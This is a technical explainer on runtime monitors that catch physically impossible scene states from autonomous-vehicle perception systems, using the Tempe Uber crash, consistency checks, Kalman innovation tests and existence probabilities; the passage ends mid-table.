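# Runtime monitoring of learned perception systems for physically impossible scene states

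## Perception systems and runtime monitors

A learned perception system turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the objects around a machine. Each entry gives an object's position, size, velocity and class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and an identity number that should stay the same over time. A self-driving car or mobile robot uses this list, called the scene state, to plan its movements. Neural networks do most of the processing, and some of their mistakes produce a scene that could not exist: a van vanishes from an open road, or two parked cars occupy the same space. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the system's outputs during operation and raises an alarm when a stated property fails. It can catch errors of this kind without information about how the real objects are arranged.

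### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. These detections came in good time, but the software misinterpreted them.

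| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
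| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully on its path |

"Other" meant an unknown object. The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, the positions where the system had already detected it. Whenever the software changed the woman's class, it dropped her tracking history and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. When her class stayed the same for a moment, the software again predicted that she would move, but along the lane like a car or a cyclist, although she was walking across it.

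The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to suppress braking for the next second to guard against false alarms, and then to slow the car only gradually, because the hardest braking the software permitted could no longer prevent the collision. The human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian by braking as hard as possible within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, that is, by roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

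A consistency check could have raised an alarm about two seconds before the last useful moment for braking. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the crash as a motivating case and proposes a rule that the system must give each new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In the table, the one-second grace period ends 4.6 seconds before impact, and the system breaks the rule at 4.2 seconds, when it changes the object's class from "other" to "vehicle".

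This estimate favors the monitor. The rule tracks an object by its identity number, but the Uber software treated each reclassified object as new. If the number changed along with the class, the monitor would have received a series of short-lived objects, each obeying the rule. It would then have needed to check for a solid object disappearing in plain view while another appears in the same place. Class changes are also common enough that many must be harmless. In a six-frame example from KITTI, a public driving dataset, Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a detector changing an object's label from cyclist to pedestrian within a fifth of a second. They suggest relaxing the rule to require, for example, a correct class in four frames out of five.

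This kind of check could not have determined what the object was. The labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" could not all be correct for the same object, but choosing the most frequent or most recent one would not have helped, because the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. If the lidar software had labelled her "vehicle" consistently for five seconds, the rule would not have flagged the error.

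Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version and reported that it would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping the history because the new version included other changes.

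### From one frame to a scene state

The errors in Tempe arose at specific stages of a pipeline that most such systems share in some form. The pipeline begins with a frame, which is either one camera image or the cloud of 3D points measured in one lidar sweep. The Uber vehicle carried a roof lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars with ranges of up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. Some information is already missing at this stage, because distant objects return only a few lidar points, bad weather degrades the signal, and a parked van hides anyone behind it.

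The frame goes to a detector, a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to draw boxes around objects. Each box has a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Because a network tends to propose the same object several times, a clean-up step deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four possible errors in the output for a single frame: a missed object, a ghost object where there is nothing, a wrong class, and a wrong size. The estimated distance can also be wrong. A single camera does not measure distance, so the network must infer it from cues such as apparent size, and it can place an object many metres too near or too far even when the box fits the image perfectly.

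A tracker then links the new detections to those from earlier frames. The sequence of detections it assigns to one object is called a track, and the system computes velocity from the change in position along the track. The typical failure is an identity switch, as when two pedestrians pass each other and the tracker swaps their ID numbers, so that each is assigned the other's history. A track can also break, as in Tempe, and the system then loses the velocity estimate. Many trackers carry an object forward for a few frames when the detector loses it, which bridges short gaps but also keeps objects in the list for a while after they have gone.

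Fusion combines data from different sensors, before tracking in some designs and after it in others. The Uber software gave some sensors' tracks priority over others and favored more recent observations. Fusion can list one object twice if two sensors give different positions for it, and can discard a correct detection if it favors the wrong sensor.

The perception system outputs the scene state. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write it as a stream D, in which D(i) is the set of objects in frame i and τ(i) is the time of that frame. In their KITTI example, object 2 in frame 1, at 0.04 seconds, is a cyclist with probability 0.57. The planner reads this stream, predicts where each object will go and chooses the vehicle's motion. It has no independent information about the road, so its plan does not account for objects missing from the stream.

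Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, describe a move from separate networks for each task to large general-purpose models with broad pretraining. They still list hallucinations and failures on inputs unlike the training data among the open problems. A monitor that reads only the scene state can stay the same when the perception network changes.

### Consistency and correctness

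Safety monitors are older than learned perception. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. Such a monitor checks the system's decisions and assumes that the estimate of the surroundings is correct, but when perception is learned, the estimate itself needs checking.

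Perception systems are much harder to monitor than ordinary software because the monitor has no authoritative reference to check them against. In ordinary runtime verification, as Cheng and colleagues explain, a program can read the system's state and evaluate a property on it directly. For perception, that state is the ground truth, meaning the real arrangement of objects. People supply it during development by labelling recorded frames, but nobody supplies it on the road. Errors can therefore be detected only indirectly, and Cheng and colleagues list four signs of them: disagreement with another sensor, conflict with domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, inconsistency over time, and abnormal behaviour inside the network. Checks for physically impossible scenes rely mainly on domain knowledge and consistency over time, and some also use raw sensor data. For example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues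 want to express sanity checks that objects do not "teleport" between frames and that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point.

A little notation shows how far such a check can reach. Let s be the reported sequence of scene states, g the true sequence, and C the set of all sequences that the physical constraints allow. The monitor can test whether s belongs to C. It cannot measure the difference between s and g, because it does not have g. If the constraints are sound, then g belongs to C, and so:

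- if s lies outside C, then s differs from g, and the perception system has made an error;
- if s lies inside C, nothing follows about whether s equals g.

The inference also gives a lower bound on the error. If s is farther than some distance ε from every sequence in C, it is farther than ε from g, which is in C, so the error is larger than ε. The absence of an alarm does not put an upper bound on the error. For example, a scene state that omits a pedestrian from beginning to end passes every test of this type, because a street without a pedestrian is physically possible.

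An alarm also does not show where the error is. If the boxes of two solid cars overlap by a metre, at least one box is wrong, but the overlap alone does not show which. The monitor also relies on the assumption that g belongs to C. If the real world breaks a constraint, the monitor raises false alarms against a correct scene state.

### Online and offline monitoring

An online monitor runs while the machine operates and has only the frames up to the present. An offline monitor processes a finished recording, as the algorithm of Hekmatnejad and colleagues does. The same rule can behave differently in the two settings. If an object is missing from four frames and returns in the fifth, an offline monitor can use the return as evidence that the object was there all along. An online monitor must either raise an alarm at the first empty frame, with little evidence, or wait.

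The longer a monitor waits before reporting an error, the farther the vehicle travels. Cheng and colleagues stress the reaction time between an error and its detection, and use the example of a perception module that runs at ten frames per second. At that rate, a car moving at about 20 metres per second, the speed of the Tempe vehicle, travels 2 metres per frame. If the monitor needs five empty frames before it reports a vanished object, the car travels 10 metres in that time.

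Engineers can use offline monitoring to search recordings for failures or compare two detectors on the same drive. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ran their checks on the human-made labels of public driving datasets and found inconsistencies, which shows that a benchmark's "ground truth" is also an estimate. Their formal guarantee that running time grows only polynomially covers offline monitoring of a restricted part of their logic, so a good offline result does not prove that the same check would keep up on a moving vehicle.

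### Monitors that read confidence or activations

Many runtime monitors examine the network without using physics. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) divides the field into monitors that learn from past failures, those that check for inconsistent outputs, and those that rely on the network's own confidence or uncertainty.

Confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, since the detector already produces it, but it is unreliable. A classifier usually computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which turns the raw output xᵢ for each class into exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all classes. These probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes the network knows, even when the input belongs to none of them. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures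 of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it returned some digit with a probability of 0.95 or more.

Missed objects pose a deeper problem than overconfidence, because a detector scores only the objects it detects. If it produces no box for a pedestrian, she has no score, and the boxes for everything else in the frame may all score well. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects to five mechanisms, each a failure of a specific component inside the detector, and found that the mix of mechanisms differed markedly between benchmark images and robotics data. A developer therefore cannot assume that the pattern seen on a benchmark will hold on a robot.

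Activation-based monitors try to get around this by reading the network's intermediate values. For example, *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) attaches a small second network to CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, and leaves the detector unchanged. For each frame, it reduces every channel in selected layers to five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version reads 384 channels from two early and middle layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. From these numbers over four consecutive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, the second network estimates the probability that the detector is currently missing something.

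To label training data for the monitor, Yatbaz and colleagues marked a frame as an error if at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle had no detection of the right class within 3 metres. *LFA* (2026), which describes a similar monitor for camera images, also counts a frame as an error if a single object goes undetected, because an average precision score can hide one missed object among many good detections.

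The test used 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, 918 of them with a miss. TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for an otherwise identical monitor that used one frame at a time. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The detector's confidence scored only 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with a miss tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one very confident detection.

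Using several frames improves performance slightly, but it remains poor. Set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, TRIM also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one, or roughly 3,900 false alarms in 5,101 frames. No vehicle could rely on that signal to brake, and Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a lightweight supplement to other evidence. They tested it on one detector and one dataset. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) objects more generally to monitors that use only the detector's internal signals, because those signals sometimes look normal while the detector fails. It proposes adding knowledge from a separate general-purpose model.

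An alarm from TRIM marks a frame but does not identify the missing object. A physical check on the scene state can identify the object and the broken rule, and it needs neither labelled failures nor access to the network. If the detector finds a pedestrian for ten frames and then loses her, the check can test whether her disappearance is physically possible. But if the detector misses her in every frame, the scene state contains no trace of her, and only the raw sensor data or the network's activations could reveal her.

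## What makes a reported scene physically impossible

Whether a reported scene is physically possible depends on timing as well as positions. A pedestrian can move two metres in two seconds, but a report of the same movement in a hundredth of a second is an error. An engineer must first specify the set C of sequences that the physical constraints allow, the time step Δt between frames, and the accuracy ε that the perception system claims for its positions, sizes and speeds. A reported sequence is then impossible at accuracy ε if no sequence in C lies within ε of it, which means that ordinary measurement error cannot explain the violation.

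Whether a reported scene counts as impossible therefore depends on the stated accuracy of the system that reports it. If the boxes of two parked cars overlap by 10 centimetres, a system with a stated accuracy of 2 centimetres has made a mistake, but the overlap is within the expected error if the stated accuracy is 20 centimetres.

### Kinds of constraint

Within a single frame, solid bodies cannot share the same space, a body at rest needs something underneath it, and an object should have a plausible size for its class. From one frame to the next, an object follows a continuous path, and its speed, acceleration and turn rate have limits. Frame-to-frame checks depend on the tracker, because an identity switch between two pedestrians standing two metres apart makes both seem to jump two metres. Other constraints link the scene to the sensor; for example, a detected object must lie within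 the sensor's range and line of sight.

Constraints also differ in how strictly they hold, which determines what an engineer can conclude from an alarm. A law, such as the rule that solid bodies do not pass through one another, has no exceptions on a road. A class-dependent bound, such as a top speed for pedestrians, holds only if the object is classified correctly and the engineer has set the limit high enough. A regularity, such as cars staying on the road, usually holds, but not always.

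| Constraint | Applies to | Strength | Real scenes that seem to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies do not share space | one frame | law | none, though the boxes around them can overlap |
| A body at rest has support | one frame | law | a car on a transporter, if only the road counts as support |
| A car is less than 6 m long | one frame | class-dependent bound | a stretch limousine |
| Vehicles are on the road | one frame | regularity | a car that has skidded onto the verge |
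| An object follows a continuous path | change between frames | law | none, unless the tracker swaps identities |
| A pedestrian moves slower than 12 m/s | change between frames | class-dependent bound | a person standing on the back of a lorry |
| A detected object is in the line of sight | scene and sensor | law, if the sensor model is right | an object visible in a mirror |

Practical monitors often mix all three strengths. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, designed one for roadside sensors. It requires every object to be at most 25 metres long, 5 wide and 5 high, no more than 3 metres above the road, and no faster than 80 m/s. It also treats an object as implausible if it measures less than 2 metres in both length and width and moves faster than 20 m/s. This rule uses size to pick out pedestrians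 and cyclists because not every sensor can recognise classes. Geissler and colleagues point out that this is a weakness when something hides part of an object, because the object's measured size shrinks. A half-hidden lorry can then look like a small object moving very fast.

Most of these limits are soft. A 30-metre vehicle exceeds the length limit by a fifth, so the monitor multiplies the belief assigned to it by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. It applies a similar factor, e^(−D/3.5), to an object D metres from the nearest mapped road, so the factor for an object one lane width (3.5 metres) off the road is 0.37. A soft penalty suits a regularity such as cars staying on the road, because other drivers badly need to know about a car that has just left it. But since the monitor multiplies all the factors together, a low score does not show whether the reported object violates a physical limit or is merely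 unusual.

### Why conservation laws rarely help

The table omits the best-known laws of motion, such as conservation of momentum, because a scene state does not contain enough information to check them. The total momentum Σmᵢvᵢ of a group of bodies stays constant as long as no outside force acts on them, but a scene state does not include masses, and outside forces act on road vehicles all the time. A braking car transfers momentum to the road through its tyres, and an accelerating car gains energy from fuel, which a camera cannot measure.

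Suppose a system reports that a car travelling at 10 m/s hit a stationary car and that the two moved on together at 6 m/s. Ignoring tyre forces during the impact, conservation of momentum requires 10m₁ = 6(m₁ + m₂), so the second car must have two-thirds the mass of the first. If the reported final speed were 4 m/s, the second car would need 1.5 times the mass of the first. Both ratios are ordinary, so neither report is suspicious. Only an extreme report would fail, such as one in which both cars left the collision at 12 m/s, because no pair of masses could balance the equation.

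A program can check these laws when it can read the full state of a simulation. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write code that simulates a described physical scene. At every step, its evaluation reads positions, velocities and angular velocities directly from the physics engine, the software that computes the motion. For collisions, it calculates the momentum drift ‖Δp‖/‖p₀‖, the change in total momentum relative to the starting value. For free fall, it compares the fitted acceleration with g. A scene passes if the residual is within 5%.

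Xie and colleagues regard global conservation as ill-defined for soft bodies and fluids, which lose energy as they deform or flow. They instead check necessary conditions: energy only decreases, the scene settles into a stable state, and bodies do not interpenetrate. The interpenetration check is the easiest to use in a perception monitor because it requires only positions and shapes.

### From impossibility to error

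An alarm means the reported scene is wrong if every real scene satisfies the constraint and the reported scene violates it by more than the stated accuracy allows. A false alarm therefore means that at least one of these two conditions did not hold.

The first premise fails if the engineer has written the constraint too strictly. For example, if the constraint requires cars to rest on the road, cars on a transporter violate it, and the monitor raises an alarm about a correct report. The correct constraint is weaker and requires a car to rest on the road or on something able to carry it. The monitor then accepts the cars on the transporter as long as the scene state includes the transporter. If the detector has found the cars but missed the transporter, the scene state has nothing supporting the cars, and the alarm is correct because an object is missing.

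A monitor whose acceleration limit allows only for braking would reject a correct report of a crash. A car that hits a wall at 10 m/s may stop within a tenth of a second, a deceleration of 100 m/s², roughly ten times what brakes can achieve. Bounds written by experts can be wrong even when the state is fully known. Experts working on PhysCodeBench wrote 436 assertions about simulated scenes, for example that a ball's first rebound should reach between 60% and 95% of its starting height. Their own reference simulations failed 1.4% of these assertions.

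The second premise is harder to establish for overlap checks, because the law applies to bodies but the monitor compares boxes. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, stand side by side with their centres 1.95 metres apart, which leaves a gap of 15 centimetres. If the detector draws each box 2 metres wide, the boxes overlap by 5 centimetres although the cars do not touch. A sound check therefore reports an error only when the overlap exceeds 2ℓ + 2ε, where ℓ is the furthest each box can extend beyond the body on the side facing the other, and ε is the largest error in each position. With ℓ = 0.1 metres and ε = 0.2 metres, the threshold is 0.6 metres.

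A small allowance for overlap does not work for an articulated lorry. The front of the trailer sits above the rear of the tractor, so separate boxes around the two can overlap by a metre or more even when both are exact. A single box around the whole lorry avoids this overlap, but when the lorry bends around a corner, the box also covers road that the lorry does not occupy on the inside of the turn, where a cyclist may be waiting. The monitor needs either an exemption for coupled vehicles or shapes that follow the bodies more closely.

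Reflections can also cause false detections. A camera facing a shop window may pick up the reflection of a passing car, and the detector may then report a car inside the shop. If the monitor has a map that includes the building, it correctly raises an alarm because the car's box overlaps the wall. Without the map, the reflected car moves smoothly at a normal speed and breaks none of the monitor's rules. Radar has a similar problem, and Geissler and colleagues list highly reflective objects among the causes of false detections in roadside networks.

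### A speed check with numbers

Suppose the system reports a pedestrian 2 metres farther along after 0.1 seconds. The implied speed is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and the fastest sprinters reach only about 12 m/s. At that speed a person covers 1.2 metres in the time available, so measurement error must account for the other 0.8 metres. If each position is accurate to within ε, the two errors can add up to at most 2ε. A displacement d is therefore impossible only if

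d > v_max Δt + 2ε.

Here the condition is 2 > 1.2 + 2ε, so ε must be below 0.4 metres. A lidar at short range should meet this condition easily, but a single camera estimating the distance to a faraway pedestrian may not.

Measurement errors rarely have a sharp limit, so engineers usually describe them by a standard deviation σ. If the errors in the two frames are independent, the displacement between them has a standard deviation of √2σ. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.15 metres in a tenth of a second, and noise has to supply the remaining 1.85 metres of the jump. With normally distributed noise, the chance of a forward jump at least this large depends heavily on σ:

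| σ of each position | Standard deviation of the displacement | Chance per pair of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.14 m | practically zero |
| 0.5 m | 0.71 m | 0.4% |
| 1.0 m | 1.41 m | 10% |

At ten frames per second, the jump would occur about every 20 seconds for σ = 0.5 metres and about once a second for σ = 1 metre. In both cases, the perception system is performing at its stated accuracy, so an alarm would be false.

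Measuring speed over a longer interval makes real errors easier to distinguish from noise. With σ = 1 metre, noise adds about 14 m/s to a speed calculated over 0.1 seconds, but only 1.4 m/s over a full second. A report that a pedestrian moved 20 metres in one second is therefore an error even at this noise level. However, the monitor must wait a second before raising the alarm.

Acceleration is even more sensitive to noise because calculating it takes three positions. Its standard deviation is √6σ/Δt², which comes to 24 m/s² for σ = 0.1 metres and frames 0.1 seconds apart. This is more than twice the deceleration of a car under maximum braking. An acceleration limit is of little use on raw positions at this frame rate, so monitors use the reported speeds or smooth the track first.

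### The innovation test

A fixed speed limit ignores how the object was moving before. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking, takes this into account. For each new frame, it uses a motion model to predict the object's state x̂, such as its position and velocity, together with a covariance matrix P that describes the uncertainty of the prediction. It then compares the prediction with the new measurement z. The difference is the innovation ν, and S is the covariance it should have:

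ν = z − Hx̂

S = HPHᵀ + R

The matrix H selects the parts of the state that the sensor measures, and R is the covariance of the measurement noise. The test statistic is the normalised innovation squared:

q = νᵀS⁻¹ν

In one dimension, q is the square of the number of standard deviations between prediction and measurement. If the motion model is right and all the noise is Gaussian, q follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has components. The monitor flags a measurement when q exceeds a chosen percentile of that distribution. The 99% threshold is 9.21 for a two-dimensional position and 13.28 for position and velocity together, which have four components.

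If the walking pedestrian's predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres along each axis and the measured position has one of 0.3 metres, the diagonal entries of S are 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. An innovation of 1.85 metres then gives q = 1.85²/0.13 ≈ 26, far above the threshold of 9.21. If the measurement's standard deviation is 1 metre instead, q is only about 3.3, and the filter accepts the same jump.

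A measurement that fails this test is improbable under the model, but not necessarily impossible. The 99% threshold rejects 1% of correct measurements by design. With 30 objects at ten frames per second, the monitor runs 300 tests a second, so even a perfect model would produce about three false alarms each second. A person who suddenly starts running can also fail the test, because the motion model did not allow for such a sudden change.

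In *World Model Online Evaluation*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the driver-assistance company Zenseact, Dalevi and Sjöberg (2026) modified this test. They found that the measurement noise of a real learned perception system had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so they modelled it with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. At the same standard deviation, this distribution puts 1.3% of values more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. Thresholds from the chi-square table would therefore flag far more measurements than intended.

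Dalevi and Sjöberg also object that S grows when the filter is uncertain, which can hide large errors or delay their detection. In a linear filter with fixed noise settings, S does not depend on the measured values, so this objection applies mainly to nonlinear filters and to objects that the detector has lost for a while. They instead use Ψ = eᵀR⁻¹e, where e is the difference between the measurement and a smoothed estimate that also uses later frames. They set the threshold at the 99.25th percentile of Ψ in recorded data for cars, the 99th for trucks and the 90th for pedestrians. By construction, about one in ten pedestrian measurements in that data exceeds the threshold, however accurate the perception system is. If the system later improves, fewer measurements will exceed the threshold until someone resets it using new data.

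### Results from three monitors

Geissler and colleagues built their monitor into the program that merges object lists from several roadside sensors. It checks each sensor's objects against the limits described above, compares sensors whose fields of view overlap, and then checks the merged list. For each object, it divides a total weight of 1 among three options, which are that the object exists, that it does not exist, and that the evidence is inconclusive. The probability of existence is the first weight plus half the third. When a small object moves too fast, the monitor transfers all the weight for existence to the inconclusive option, so an object that was certain to exist drops to a probability of 0.5.

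The monitor was tested on three simulated faults. On a 600-metre stretch of motorway with 12 radars, one radar was turned by a few degrees and, in a separate run, made to accept false tracks too easily. At a city junction with two lidars, one lidar was given a blind spot like that from a splash of mud. Each fault lowered the average probability of existence nearby. The pattern of missed objects helped identify the faulty sensor: the turned radar and the dirty lidar missed objects that neighbouring sensors detected, while the radar with too many false tracks made its neighbours appear to miss objects. The experiment assumed one fault at a time and used averages over five-second intervals, so it shows that such checks can reveal a faulty sensor, but not how reliably they can assess a single object.

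*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor for individual objects that combines a check against lidar data with a check on each object's recent motion. The motion check calculates the acceleration and turn rate between two successive reports, then uses them to predict the second position from the first. It raises an alarm if the acceleration exceeds 7 m/s² in either direction, if the object turns faster than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, or if the predicted and reported positions disagree. Each violation must exceed the margin of error.

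Buerkle and colleagues added errors to correct object lists from the driving simulator CARLA. When errors were rare, the motion check caught more than 95% of position jumps larger than 0.4 metres. It became less effective as errors grew more frequent, because an error that lasts for several frames begins to look like a consistent history. The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%, and checking about 30 objects took 13 milliseconds on a low-power processor.

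Brief speed errors are also easier to detect than constant ones. Over short intervals, the smallest detectable brief error is 7δt + √2Δv, where δt is the time between frames and Δv is the uncertainty of the speed. With δt = 0.1 seconds and Δv = 1 m/s, this comes to 2.1 m/s, close to the 2 m/s measured in the experiment. A constant speed error produces no acceleration, so the monitor can detect it only from a mismatch between the object's reported speed and its change in position. Even an error of 6 m/s shifts the predicted position by just 0.6 metres in a tenth of a second, and the check reliably caught constant errors only above 6 m/s. Buerkle and colleagues regard 3 m/s as critical for safety, so the check does not reliably catch all safety-critical constant errors.

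Dalevi and Sjöberg searched logs from a real perception system on roads around Gothenburg for useful training data, so their methods can wait a few seconds before flagging an error. The simplest motion method checks whether an object's successive boxes overlap as much as they should at its reported speed. The most elaborate, factor graph optimisation, fits the object's whole path within a time window at once, using a motion model that allows for turns. To measure recall, the share of errors a method finds, Dalevi and Sjöberg added artificial offsets, jumps and drifts to 100 cars, 100 trucks and 35 pedestrians. To measure precision, the share of flagged objects that really were inconsistent, they ran the methods on unaltered logs and judged the flagged objects by hand. The factor graph results below are for three-second windows.

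| Object | Method | Recall, moderate errors | Recall, severe errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | box overlap | 92% | 90% | 28% |
| Cars | factor graph | 32% | 93% | 79% |
| Trucks | box overlap | 99.6% | 99.6% | 15% |
| Trucks | factor graph | 74% | 95% | 72% |
| Pedestrians | box overlap | 98% | 97% | 44% |
| Pedestrians | factor graph | 76% | 94% | 78% |

The box-overlap method finds nearly every error because it flags far too much. The factor graph flags much less, but it misses about two-thirds of the moderate errors in cars. Recall was measured on artificial errors and precision on natural ones, so the thesis does not show what share of the system's own errors the methods would find.

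In most of the false alarms that Dalevi and Sjöberg inspected, the reported position and velocity agreed with each other and looked reasonable, but the motion model was too stiff to follow the object's actual path. These alarms occurred because the real motion did not satisfy the constraint, which violates the first premise. About a quarter of the objects the factor graph flagged were false alarms, which may be tolerable when choosing training data but would be a serious problem if each alarm triggered the brakes.

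### Possible scenes that are false

A reported scene can pass every check and still be false. Shifting every reported position one metre to the left, for example, leaves the objects' sizes, speeds and distances from one another unchanged. If a camera overestimates all distances by 10%, the reported scene is 10% larger and its objects appear to move 10% faster, but their sizes and speeds will usually stay within physical limits.

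Both early studies include errors that left the objects' motion plausible. Buerkle and colleagues moved objects a constant distance away from the vehicle, and their motion check could not detect the error at any size they tested. Their lidar check had independent evidence of where the objects were, and with grid cells half a metre wide it reliably detected errors of 0.7 metres or more. The misaligned radar on the simulated motorway reported a rotated scene in which every vehicle still moved normally. The fault was detectable because vehicles appeared to drift off the mapped road and the radar's output conflicted with that of neighbouring radars.

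Omissions can be just as consistent, as a July 2026 recall illustrates. On 20 June, an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Quartz (2026) places the incident in Las Vegas. Nobody had closed off the scene with cones. According to Zoox, quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

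If the system never detects the smoke, the scene state describes an ordinary street, which is physically possible. Smoke is not solid, so the rules about overlap and support do not apply to it, and because it was never tracked, no track breaks off and no object jumps. The scene also remains possible without the fire engines and firefighters behind the smoke, if the system has never detected them. To find such omissions, *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a monitor that searches lidar data for objects the main system has missed, assuming that all relevant objects are visible to the vehicle.

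NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers an earlier Zoox recall, describes rare situations in which a stopped vehicle could drive off while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. The scene state would first include the person and then omit them, and a monitor could examine that change.

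## When an object's disappearance is an error

A person lying beside a stopped robotaxi, as in the earlier Zoox recall, is still there after the perception system stops detecting them. Object persistence is the requirement that a solid object stay in the scene state unless there is an admissible reason for its absence. Solid objects do not cease to exist, so a disappearance without such a reason is a perception error. This requirement is difficult to apply because objects leave the scene state all the time on an ordinary street, mostly for harmless reasons.

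### Existence, visibility, detection and identity

An object exists if it is physically present. It is visible if a sensor has a clear line to enough of its surface, within the sensor's range. The system detects it if the network draws a box around it in the current frame, and it keeps its identity if the tracker assigns that box to its existing track. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and comes out on the other side, where the detector misses her for a few frames and the tracker then gives her a new number:

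| Moment | Exists | Visible | Detected | Keeps identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in the open | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Behind the van | yes | no | no | no box to assign |
| Just out from behind the van | yes | yes | no | no box to assign |
| Detected again | yes | yes | yes | no |

When a person is hidden behind a van, a scene state built only from current detections has no entry for her, even though neither the detector nor the tracker has failed. The entry is also missing when the detector misses her in the open, which is an error. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor has to work out whether she should have been visible. The tracker makes an error if it gives her a new number when she returns, so the monitor should also look for a new track that begins where the old one ended, as with the Tempe crash.

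### Admissible reasons for absence

Each reason requires different information, and each can excuse a real error if that information is wrong.

| Reason for absence | Information the monitor needs | How it can excuse a real error |
|---|---|---|
| The object left the field of view or the sensor's range | sensor coverage and the vehicle's own motion | the assumed range is shorter than the real one |
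| Another object hides it | position and size of the nearer object | the nearer object is a ghost, or its box is too large |
| The vehicle's own body hides it | the blind zone around each sensor | the system treats a blind zone as empty road |
| It entered a vehicle or building | positions of doors, and whether the vehicle is standing still | a pedestrian walks past the door, and the detector misses her |
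| It merged with a group | the group's extent, and if possible the number of people in it | one person steps out of the group into the road |

A reason counts only if the object could have reached the place in question. Let d be the distance from its last reported position to the nearest exit or hiding place, T the time since then, v_max its top speed and ε the accuracy of the position. The reason is admissible only if

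d ≤ v_max T + ε.

At the sprinting limit of 12 m/s, a pedestrian can move 1.2 metres in one frame of 0.1 seconds. Adding the accuracy of 0.3 metres gives a bound of 1.5 metres. If a pedestrian was last reported 5 metres from the nearest van, doorway or edge of the view, none of these can explain why the pedestrian is missing from the next frame. Half a second after the last report, the bound has grown to 6.3 metres, and the nearest of them becomes a possible explanation.

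The test is strictest right after an object disappears, when there is the least evidence of an error. At ten frames per second, a detector that finds a visible pedestrian in 90% of frames misses her about once a second. An alarm at every miss would be useless, so the monitor needs to weigh several misses together.

### Existence probability

Let r be the probability that a track corresponds to a real object, and let p be the probability that the detector finds the object in one frame if it exists. A miss has probability 1 − p if the object exists and probability 1 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, a miss changes r to

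r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + (1 − r)) = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp).

Each miss multiplies the odds r/(1 − r) by 1 − p. If r starts at 0.99 and p = 0.9, the odds fall from 99 to 9.9 after one miss, 0.99 after two and 0.099 after three.

| Consecutive misses | r if p = 0.9 | r if p = 0.5 | r if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
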